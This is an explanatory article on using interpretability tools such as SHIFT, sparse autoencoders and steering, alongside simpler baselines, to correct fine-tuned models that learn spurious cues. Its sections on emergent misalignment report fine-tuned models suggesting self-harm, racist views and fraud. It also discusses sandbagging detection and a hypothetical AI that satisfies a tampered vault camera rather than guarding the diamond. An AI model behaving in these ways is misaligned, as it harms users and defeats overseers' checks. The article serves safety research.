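# Using interpretability to correct what fine-tuned models learn from misleading data

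## Why fine-tuned models learn the wrong rule, and the tools for looking inside them

Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training that adapts an existing neural network, such as a language model, to a particular task. The fine-tuning examples often fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer wants a model to read short biographies and sort professors from nurses, but every professor in the training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. Sorting by profession and sorting by gender then give the same answer on every example, so both rules get the same training score.

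Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built this case from Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies. They trained a simple classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On that set, a classifier that had learned only profession would match the profession label 100% of the time and the gender label 50%, and one that had learned only gender would do the reverse. Theirs matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%, so it had mostly learned gender.

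Gender is the *spurious cue* here, a property of the inputs that predicts the training label but that the developer doesn't want the model to use. Profession is the *intended signal*, the property the developer does want it to use. The training set contained no *disambiguating data*, meaning labelled examples in which the cue and the signal predict different labels, such as biographies of male nurses and female professors.

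Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to fix such a model by finding the unwanted concept inside the network. SHIFT deletes the concept from a trained classifier, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes it during fine-tuning, and BLOCK-EM penalizes its growth. Preventative steering instead adds the concept to the activations during training, as a "persona vector", so that the network's weights shift away from it to compensate. Researchers still dispute whether any of these methods works better than a simpler remedy applied without examining the network's internals.

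### The intended signal is often there too

The professor–nurse set is a worst case because the cue always predicts the label. Milder cases are common. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that appeared to recognize pneumonia but relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals left in their X-ray scans. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a standard collection of sentence pairs, words like "never" appear in contradictory pairs so often that a model can score well by detecting those words.

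One reason a network prefers the cue is simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label and to neglect harder ones that predict it just as well. Kirichenko and her co-authors tested whether such networks learn the harder feature at all, and found that they mostly do.

Their main test bed was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues pasted onto new backgrounds. Most birds appear on a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The usual score for such data is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by each combination of label and spurious cue (four groups in this case). A network trained on data where the background matched the bird 95% of the time had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey,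 the same network reached 93.7%. Even when the background had always matched the bird in training, the grey backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could recognize the birds well, but the original backgrounds overrode that information in their predictions.

Pretraining on a huge general image collection gave that network an advantage. But the result also held without pretraining, on composite pictures with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the network got 0% of the worst group right. Even then, a simple classifier fitted to its last internal representation, using a balanced set, could identify the harder object in two of the three pairings. The exception under this perfect correlation was the pairing with the largest gap in difficulty, digits with photographs of cars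 and trucks.

### Older remedies and the labels they need

The first generation of fixes worked on the data and the training objective. The best known is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large networks. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

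minimize over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

where θ stands for the network's weights. Taken alone, this did little. A large network can fit every training example, so even its worst group has almost no training loss left to reduce; on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with hair colour as the label and gender as the cue, worst-group test accuracy stayed at 41.1%, exactly where ordinary training had left it. The objective only began to bite once they kept the network from fitting the data perfectly. With training cut short, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst CelebA group, against 25.0% for ordinary training cut short in the same way, and average accuracy fell by a few points at most.

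Group DRO needs training data in which each example has a group label as well as a task label, and every group has members. In the professor–nurse set, two of the four groups are empty. The gender rule works well even on the worse of the other two, so the objective doesn't penalize it.

Other methods try to avoid using group labels. Several train one network, treat the examples it fits poorly as the likely minority, and give those examples more weight when training a second network. This reduces the need for annotation, but it can only reweight examples already in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues also note that these methods choose their settings on validation data rich in minority examples, so they still use disambiguating labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) acknowledges that its own method does too.

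If the network already contains the intended signal, correcting it may take less computation: retrain only the last layer, which turns internal features into an answer, on a small set where the groups are equal in size. Kirichenko and her co-authors did this in minutes on a single processor and matched or beat more elaborate methods. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the gain in worst-group accuracy but found that some spurious correlations survived. The method also still requires disambiguating data, in the form of the small balanced set. Researchers were still studying it in late 2025, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

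All of these are *non-interpretability baselines*, which change the data, prompts, output-level loss or training length without identifying a concept inside the model. The term also covers much newer remedies, some of which need no group labels.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the *activation*. The weights are the stored numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss on some training examples. Many of the experiments on language models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that saves memory and compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices.

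A *direction* is a unit vector v in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The dot product x·v then measures how much of the concept an activation x contains. This method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, and the assumption works surprisingly often.

The older way to find a concept's direction is to use examples labeled for that concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces this line of work, called concept erasure, back to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the axes along which data vary most) in 2016. Ravfogel and colleagues later trained a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. LEACE, from 2023, erases the concept with a closed-form formula.

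Erasure works on the model's internals, but it fails on the professor–nurse set for the same reason as the data-based remedies. The gender and profession labels in that set are identical, so a classifier trained on one is also trained on the other, and erasing its direction erases profession along with gender. Marks and colleagues review optimizing for the worst group, reweighting, retraining and erasing, and conclude that all of them need disambiguating labels. The exceptions they know of come from a smaller literature on image models and image-text models.

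A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a separate network that learns, from activations on ordinary text, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each entry i in the dictionary is a *feature* (some papers call it a latent), with a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x) that depends on the input. The vector b is a constant bias, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalizes large error and large total strength, and the second penalty drives most of the strengths to zero. Marks and colleagues gave their dictionaries 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

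An SAE learns features without being given a list of concepts to find. A researcher then names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This method works poorly for the network's individual neurons because most of them respond to several unrelated things.

A toy example with three numbers instead of hundreds may help. Say the token is a word from a nurse's biography, with activation x = (3.0, 0.2, 1.2), and only two features are active:

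| Part of the sum | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, "female-associated language" | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0) |
| Feature 2, "hospital work" | 1.5 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.9, 0, 1.2) |
| Bias | | | (0.1, 0.1, 0) |
| Error | | | (0, 0.1, 0) |
| Total | | | (3.0, 0.2, 1.2) |

*Ablation* removes a concept from the activation. For a single feature, the simplest form sets its strength to zero:

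x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Zeroing feature 1 changes the activation to (1.0, 0.2, 1.2). A gentler form sets the feature's strength to its average over many inputs. A third form requires only a direction, not an SAE, and projects that direction out of the activation: x′ = x − (x·v)v. In the example, that gives (0, 0.2, 1.2). Projection removes more than zeroing because hospital work also points partly along the first axis, and that part of its contribution is removed too. When two concepts overlap, as gender and nursing plausibly do inside a language model, the choice of form affects how much of the intended signal survives.

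*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. With α = −2 and the direction of feature 1, steering has the same effect on this token as zeroing the feature. On a token where feature 1 is inactive, zeroing changes nothing, but steering still subtracts 2 and may push the activation to a value the network rarely produces. Too much steering therefore makes the text incoherent. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) limited this by raising each feature's steering strength only as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

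### Emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues studied a different kind of wrong generalization called *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues came across it in 2025 after fine-tuning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained unmarked security holes. The models learned to write insecure code. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), the models also began to suggest self-harm and voice racist views in reply to questions unrelated to code.

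Wang and colleagues reproduced this result and found that the training data didn't have to be code. They generated bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers to the same questions did not. One model trained only on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

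A widely used set of bad medical advice comes from Turner and colleagues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes it as ordinary health questions with dangerous but plausible-sounding answers, all written by GPT-4o. Kaczér and colleagues used a similar set, from a different source, on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Afterwards 19.75% were, against none after training on correct medical answers. Insecure code had a much weaker effect on this model, at 4.01%. (Each figure comes from a single run.)

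As with the professors and nurses, the data fit two rules, "give bad advice about medicine" and "be a malicious character", because the training set has no questions from outside medicine to separate them. Wang and colleagues have fairly direct evidence that the broad rule fits. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, looked for features that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad examples, and tested the leading candidates by steering with them to see which changed the model's behaviour. The one with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature lowered the loss on every set of bad advice, meaning the model found those answers easier to predict, and raised it on nearly every set of good advice.

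Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the villain explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, where they found that the harm is quite local. The closer a test question was to the training data in the original model's activations, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil persona didn't show this pattern. The researchers also compared "misalignment directions" taken from different fine-tuned models. In the open model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly orthogonal (−0.04), and ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

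That seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose features worked across models trained on both code and advice. The two groups used different models and extracted their directions differently, so the results may not conflict. Still, anyone who finds a direction on one dataset and uses it on another has to show that it carries over.

A single method is also unlikely to fix both kinds of failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) treats them as separate. One test model had learned to link the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews with middling-to-good ratings, and another was emergently misaligned. Training the models to give consistent answers across samples and phrasings generally reduced emergent misalignment but left reliance on the "ambiance" cue roughly unchanged.

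### Measuring it

In the standard test, the fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions many times each, and a second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues use these cut-offs, as does *Alignment Pretraining*. Wang and colleagues use 44 questions and a stricter five-point scale, on which only the top two grades count as misaligned, and they resample any incoherent answer. Because of these differences, percentages from the two protocols are not comparable.

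A low misalignment rate is weak evidence by itself that a remedy works. Only coherent answers can count as misaligned, so a remedy that reduces the model to gibberish gets a perfect score. A remedy that stops the model from learning anything also scores well, since the Qwen model's misalignment rate before fine-tuning is 0.08%, lower than the rate with most defences. An evaluation therefore also needs to report the share of incoherent answers and *in-domain performance*, which is how well the fine-tuned model does the narrow task it was trained on, even if that task is to give bad advice.

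In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) defend giving a model credit for bad medical advice as a deliberately hard test, since the model must keep a bad habit in one area without showing it anywhere else. In most real fine-tuning, the task is harmless and doesn't conflict with safety in this way. The criterion does at least identify a remedy that works by blocking learning in general.

The measure of misalignment is itself rough. Eight questions is very few, so Li and colleagues assembled 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They also had people grade 200 answers and compared those grades with the scores from their judge, which rated "evilness" from 0 to 100. The rank correlation was 0.60, which they regard as reliable. It seems adequate for telling a 20% misalignment rate from a 1% rate, but rather shaky for ranking two methods that differ by a point or two.

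Small features of the training data can also make a fix appear to work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model first on bad financial advice, then on good, then on bad again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice no longer brought it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

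## The argument for correcting a model from the inside

Group DRO, last-layer retraining and concept erasure all need examples in which the cue and the signal indicate different labels. Developers can usually collect some. Marks and colleagues based their case for working on a model's internals on problems where collecting such examples is impossible, or at least very hard.

In *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, Marks (2024) imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and gets a good score when the diamond appears on the vault camera. "The diamond is safe" and "the camera shows a diamond" agree in every case the overseers can check. If someone tampers with the camera, it can show a diamond that is no longer there, but then the overseers don't know which label to give. Marks also considers a model trained to sort statements into true and false. "What is true" and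 "what the overseer believes" give the same labels on statements that people can judge reliably, and nobody has the right labels for harder statements.

He turned these cases into a formal problem with two classifiers, f and g. Classifier f does the intended task, and g does something close to it. On an ambiguous subset A of the inputs, f(x) = g(x) for every x, so comparing their outputs there can't distinguish them. A researcher gets labelled examples from A, along with both classifiers' activations on them, and has to work out which classifier is more accurate on the whole task. The researcher can also use general unlabelled text. In the "relaxed" version, but not the "hard" version, the researcher also sees unlabelled inputs from outside A.

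The argument for correcting a model from the inside then runs as follows:

1. For some tasks, nobody can get disambiguating data.
2. A network can compute two rules differently even if they agree on every training input.
3. An interpretability tool can expose the difference without disambiguating labels.
4. A person can look at the concepts the tool finds and judge which ones are irrelevant to the task.
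5. Removing the irrelevant concepts leaves a model that follows the intended rule.

All five are plausible for the professors and nurses. They get shakier as the task gets closer to the diamond or to truth.

### Whether the data is really out of reach

A commenter who replied to Marks doubted that the problem would come up much if developers put as much effort into creating the missing data as they would otherwise put into interpretability. That seems right for many ordinary cues, since a developer who lacks biographies of male nurses, for example, can find some.

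Manufactured data can introduce a new misleading cue. Suppose a developer wants to detect "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms, but has no natural examples, so they generate artificial ones with a complicated procedure. The detector may learn to recognize the procedure instead of sandbagging. More effort also doesn't help with statements whose truth people can't judge, because the labelers don't know the answer.

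Unlabelled data can sometimes help when the cue predicts the label perfectly in the labelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced a method for this case, called DivDis, and tested it on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of sentence pairs, all modified to make the correlation complete. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled data, but an extra loss term pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled inputs to be independent of each other, so one head may pick up the cue and another the signal. Someone then has to choose a head, for example by checking each against a few labelled examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) describes this family of methods as relying only on additional unlabelled data.

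Perfect correlation doesn't by itself make it necessary to look inside the model. But DivDis needs inputs on which the two rules disagree, so it can be used in Marks's relaxed version of the problem but not in the hard version, which provides no such inputs.

### Which rule a classifier learns

It is well established that many different networks can fit the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equal scores on held-out data often behave very differently in real use. This supports the claim that the data doesn't determine what a network computes, but it doesn't help predict which rule a network will learn.

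Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 37 properties that a text can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing code or telling lies. The researchers built training sets in which two of these properties always went together. In one set, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose, and the classifier learned to sort them into two categories named only X and Y. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it was sorting by language or by the presence of code. They built sets for 663 of the 666 possible pairs and trained on each pair both ways round (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for 1,326 comparisons in all.

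The winner turned out to be very predictable. The researchers gave each property a single number, its "feature strength", which works like a chess rating (a "feature" here is a property of the text, not an SAE feature):

s(A) − s(B) ≈ average log-odds of sorting by A rather than by B on the test passages

They then left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the model, and for 96.5% when they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier on the activations of the unmodified model. Language was among the strongest properties. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, and largely remained so on the much bigger Qwen3.6-27B, although harmfulness became more competitive. A lie detector trained on data with an accidental cue is therefore likely to learn to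 detect the cue instead of lying.

With probes, a property's strength closely tracked how far the property moved the model's average activation, but this relationship was much weaker with fine-tuned models. The strengths for probes and fine-tuned models agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.63). Marks and his co-authors first tested SHIFT on a linear classifier, so success there may not carry over to fine-tuning a whole network.

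The Redwood researchers also tried naming the intended property in the training prompt, for example with an instruction to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain. In most cases where fine-tuned classifiers had been favouring a different property, this moved them towards the named one, and on the 27B model it worked even for lying. It had little effect on the probes. The method still weakens any claim that interpretability is the only option for the hard version of the problem, because it uses neither disambiguating data nor access to the model's internals.

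They also added one of the two missing combinations to the data, labelled according to the intended property. The classifier then got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. But this failed systematically once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 in natural log-odds (odds of more than 300,000 to 1). Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying, for which adding some disambiguating data may not be enough.

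These results deserve some caution. People designed the experiments and wrote them up, but AI tools did much of the work, and the researchers didn't review the code in detail. They estimate around an 80% chance that the overall story is correct, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

### Exposing the difference without labels

The tool in SHIFT is a score for how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's success on the ambiguous data. Let m be the classifier's loss on an example, −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability it gives to the training label. The feature's effect is the change in loss when its strength drops to zero:

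effect of feature i = m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients. The simplest estimate is −fᵢ(x) · ∂m/∂fᵢ. If a feature has strength 2 and the gradient is −0.3, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6, and the classifier evidently relies on it. (On their small model they used a more accurate version that takes the gradient at ten points between zero and the actual strength.)

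The calculation uses only the training labels, so the claim that a tool needs no disambiguating labels is correct in a narrow sense. Whether the result is readable depends on the dictionary. The score also covers the SAE's error term, so a researcher can learn that something unexplained matters to the classifier without being able to tell what it is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that SAEs have shown promise with scarce or corrupted data, particularly if the spurious cue is simple, but often fail on inputs unlike the training data.

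A reader of Marks's post objected that the researchers may have relied on unambiguous data to tell gender from profession. They had interpreted each feature by reading passages from the Pile, a huge general text collection that surely includes female professors and male nurses. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough, since a feature that responds only to female pronouns is easy to recognize. The biographies couldn't rule out a feature for "female pronouns that refer to a nurse", but he considered that a rather crazy hypothesis. He conceded that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviours.

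It is also possible to look for the cue in the weights. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that needs neither labels nor an SAE. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA and takes the total change to a weight matrix, ΔW. The leading pair of singular vectors of ΔW, u and v, describes the single strongest pattern in that change: v is what the layer reads and u is what it writes. GRASP assumes this pattern is the cue, discards the fine-tuned copy and starts again, now removing the pattern from every gradient g:

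g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Their theorem bounds how well u and v match the cue's true directions, u_S and v_S:

|u·u_S| · |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖ / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

Here a is the average strength of the cue's pull on the weights, ‖μ‖ is the size of the task's average pull, and r measures how varied the task is. The match is good if the cue pulls much harder than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pairing of cue and task is unlikely under the pretrained model, as when every coding answer comes from someone hiding malicious intent. A model trained on ordinary text would already link nursing with women, so the theorem probably guarantees little for the professor–nurse set.

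### Judging a concept and removing it

Marks himself expects human judgement to fail in the case of truth. If one classifier has a feature for "true" and the other has a feature for "true according to smart humans", both features would respond to the same passages, so a person reading those passages couldn't tell them apart. Judging the model's features would then be as hard as judging its behaviour. A commenter suggested that some other features might still reveal the difference, such as one that tracks how clever the person asking is.

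He is more hopeful about the diamond case. A classifier that predicts what the camera will show has to represent the camera, while one that predicts where the diamond is has less need to. A fairly crude tool might therefore be able to tell whether an answer depended on the classifier's representation of the camera. But data that would distinguish the two rules is most clearly out of reach for truth, where the rules probably share most of their features.

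Whether a concept is irrelevant depends partly on where the developer plans to use the model, so the judgement also involves more than reading features correctly. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), which studies models that predict from a list of human-readable concepts, points out that an expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that will predict well in practice.

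Ablating a concept can give a bad result even when the judgement behind it is correct. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation deletes the concept unconditionally, though the pretrained model may also use it for the real task. They would rather stop fine-tuning from building new reliance on the concept and leave the existing representation alone. That makes sense if the concept has legitimate uses, but it wouldn't help with a classifier whose reliance on gender comes from what the model represented before training.

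Removing the strongest cue may also just lead the model to rely on the next strongest. If the professors' biographies also came from a different website, a classifier without gender might learn the website's style. Another concern is that in the Redwood experiments, when two properties were about equally strong, roughly 40% of fine-tuning runs ended with the model giving the same answer to almost every input. With further training, a model can also learn to get around a block.

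### Known and unknown cues

Finding out what a model has learned and removing it are separate tasks. Marks and colleagues presented SHIFT as useful for both, since the person inspecting the features doesn't need to know the cue in advance. But in a later comment, Marks put most of the value on removal. He guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and he wasn't sure it is useful at all for discovering spurious correlations. The gender experiment impressed him because SHIFT could remove a known cue without labelled data that isolates gender. The only other technique he knew of that could do this was the concept bottleneck, which is arguably an interpretability method too.

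Methods that start with the data can also discover what a model has learned. *UNMASK* (2026) first searches a training set for any attribute a that changes the odds of a label, so that P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), and then tests which of those attributes the trained classifier relies on. Most datasets contain many such attributes, and a model may use only a few.

Marks's preference has an awkward consequence, however, because a developer who knows the cue well enough to name it can also use simpler remedies. The developer can put the intended rule in the prompt or delete the words that reveal the cue, and deleting them worked about as well as SHIFT on the biographies. Interpretability should have its clearest advantage where people can describe the cue but can't find it in particular words, can't prompt it away and can't collect examples without it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to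 de-bias Bias in Bios* criticizes researchers for mostly testing easier pairs, such as a review's sentiment and its product category, and reports no known work that separates sycophancy from correctness in a reward model (a model that scores answers during training).

### The terms of a fair comparison

In response to that critique, Marks distinguished showing that a method works as intended from showing that it beats the alternatives. SHIFT worked as intended on the biographies. Showing that a method beats the alternatives requires giving them the same information and access, which is easy to get wrong. Disambiguating labels count as information even if a method uses them only to choose its settings, as the reweighting methods do. If a person inspects features and recognizes gender, the rival methods should be allowed to use information about gender too. The resources needed to train an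 SAE also count, at least when nobody has published one for the model.

The newer baselines that don't use interpretability require very little extra work. Inoculation prompting requests the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked to. A KL penalty adds a term to the loss that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Early stopping ends training sooner.

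In the table, "open weights" means access to the model's weights or training code, which a developer has but a customer of a commercial fine-tuning service usually lacks. A "misaligned copy" is a copy of the model that has already learned the unwanted rule.

| Method | Disambiguating labels | Prior knowledge of the cue | Open weights | SAE | Misaligned copy | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
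| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Small balanced set |
| Concept erasure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DivDis | A few, to choose a head | No | Yes | No | No | Unlabelled inputs that separate the rules |
| Deleting cue words | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Inoculation prompting | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| KL penalty | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
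| Early stopping | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| SHIFT | No | No, but a person must recognize it | Yes | Yes | No | General text for the SAE |
| CAFT | No | No, but a person must recognize it | Yes | Optional | Usually, to find candidate directions | General text |
| BLOCK-EM | No | Yes, as an unwanted behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prompts that bring out the behaviour |
| Preventative steering | No | Yes, as a named trait | Yes | No | No | Contrasting prompts for the trait |
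| GRASP | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, from a first round of fine-tuning | No |

Preventative steering is the hardest method to classify. It uses a direction inside the model, which researchers find by comparing activations when the model follows instructions to show a trait with activations when it follows instructions to avoid it. This doesn't require an SAE or a search for an unknown concept. Marks has suggested that a linear probe used only as a classifier isn't interpretability, but that one whose direction the researcher puts to use may be. By that standard, preventative steering is an interpretability method, so a win for it would support correcting models from the inside, though it would also be evidence against SAEs being worth the effort.

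## The SHIFT experiment: removing a gender cue from a profession classifier

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is the oldest of the four methods. It corrects a classifier after training, and it needs SAEs for the underlying model, a person to read their features, and the same ambiguous data that misled the classifier. Marks and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Score each SAE feature by how much it contributes to the classifier's success on the training data, and keep the features with large scores.
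2. Read what each of these features responds to and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If the ablation has damaged the classifier, retrain it on the same data.

The first version of their paper tested this only on Pythia-70M. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2025 gives the same figures for Pythia-70M and adds a control experiment and a test on Gemma-2-2B, a much larger open model.

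### Scoring the features

The score is an estimate of what researchers call the *indirect effect*. Let m be a number that depends on the network's output, and let a be the activation of one component. Given two inputs, x_clean and x_patch, the indirect effect of a is the change in m when the network processes x_clean but a takes the value it would have on x_patch:

IE(a) = m(x_clean, with a set to a_patch) − m(x_clean)

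For example, x_clean could be "The teacher", x_patch "The teachers", and m the log-probability of "are" as the next word minus the log-probability of "is". A component that encodes that the subject is plural would then have a large positive effect.

Biographies don't come in matched pairs like this, so Marks and colleagues set a_patch to zero and use the classifier's loss as m. With more than 30,000 features in each Pythia-70M SAE, they need a gradient estimate. The simplest one, known as attribution patching, treats the effect as a straight line:

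IE(a) ≈ (∂m/∂a at a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Two forward passes through the network and one backward pass are enough to compute this for all the features together. But the straight line can be badly wrong, so Marks and colleagues used a slower method called *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

IE(a) ≈ (1/N) Σ_α (∂m/∂a at αa_clean + (1 − α)a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

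Here N is 10 and α runs over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. (The first version of the paper prints this formula without the 1/N, which makes every score ten times too large but leaves their order unchanged.)

The two estimates can be far apart. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "nurse" on some biography are 3f, where f is the strength of a feature for female pronouns. The correct label is "nurse", so the loss is log(1 + e^(−3f)). Reducing f from 2 to 0 lowers the probability of "nurse" from 99.75% to 50% and raises the loss from about 0.002 to 0.693.

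| Method | Calculation | Effect of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.693 − 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching | −0.0074 × (0 − 2) | 0.015 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | −0.424 × (0 − 2) | 0.85 |

The classifier depends entirely on this feature, but attribution patching gives it a score close to zero. At f = 2 the classifier is so confident that weakening the feature slightly barely changes the loss. Integrated gradients slightly overestimates the feature's effect, because its ten points include f = 0, where the curve is steepest, but leave out f = 2. Its error is much smaller than attribution patching's.

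In practice, attribution patching did better than this example suggests. When Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences, it was generally accurate. It underestimated effects mainly near the input, in one component of the first layer and in the early residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), where integrated gradients was clearly more accurate. This matters for the biographies because much of the gender information that SHIFT removes is right at the input.

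Marks and colleagues sum each feature's scores over the tokens of a biography, average over biographies, and keep the features whose score exceeds a threshold. They do the same for the SAEs' error terms and for the connections between components. They call the resulting graph a *sparse feature circuit*. SHIFT needs only the list of features, though the connections may help a person work out what a feature is for.

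### How good the circuits are

The main evidence that these circuits pick out the right components comes from grammar. Marks and colleagues built circuits for choosing between verb forms such as "has" and "have", and measured how much of the model's behaviour each one accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average score of the whole model, m(C) is the score when every component outside circuit C is set to its average value, and m(∅) is the score when all components are set to their average values. A perfect circuit gets 1. About 100 components accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits made from individual neurons needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for even half.

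Those numbers make the features look somewhat better than they are. The circuits include error terms, each of which contains everything an SAE failed to capture at one place in the model, and removing the residual stream error terms severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because components in the early layers mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to build the circuits.

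Someone who only wants a list of features to inspect may not need gradients at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, fit a sparse linear regression from the features z at one location straight to the label y:

minimize over A: (prediction loss of A·z against y) + λ‖A‖₁

The second term pushes most of the weights in A to zero, leaving a short list of features. The method takes one forward pass per example and no backward passes. On a task that tests generalization to a new domain, they report performance comparable to existing methods with substantially less compute. The regression finds features that predict the label, which aren't necessarily the ones a given classifier uses. For SHIFT that may not matter much, since a person reviews the list.

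### Reading and removing them

For the main experiment, Marks and colleagues averaged Pythia-70M's second-to-last-layer activations over all the words of each biography and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They chose the layer by accuracy on held-out biographies of male professors and female nurses, the only two groups in the training data, so they used no disambiguating labels to set up this classifier.

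The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues examined each one in an online tool that shows the passages where a feature is most active and the words it makes more likely. Many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse" and another that responded to passages about science and academia. They judged 55 features irrelevant and kept the other 12.

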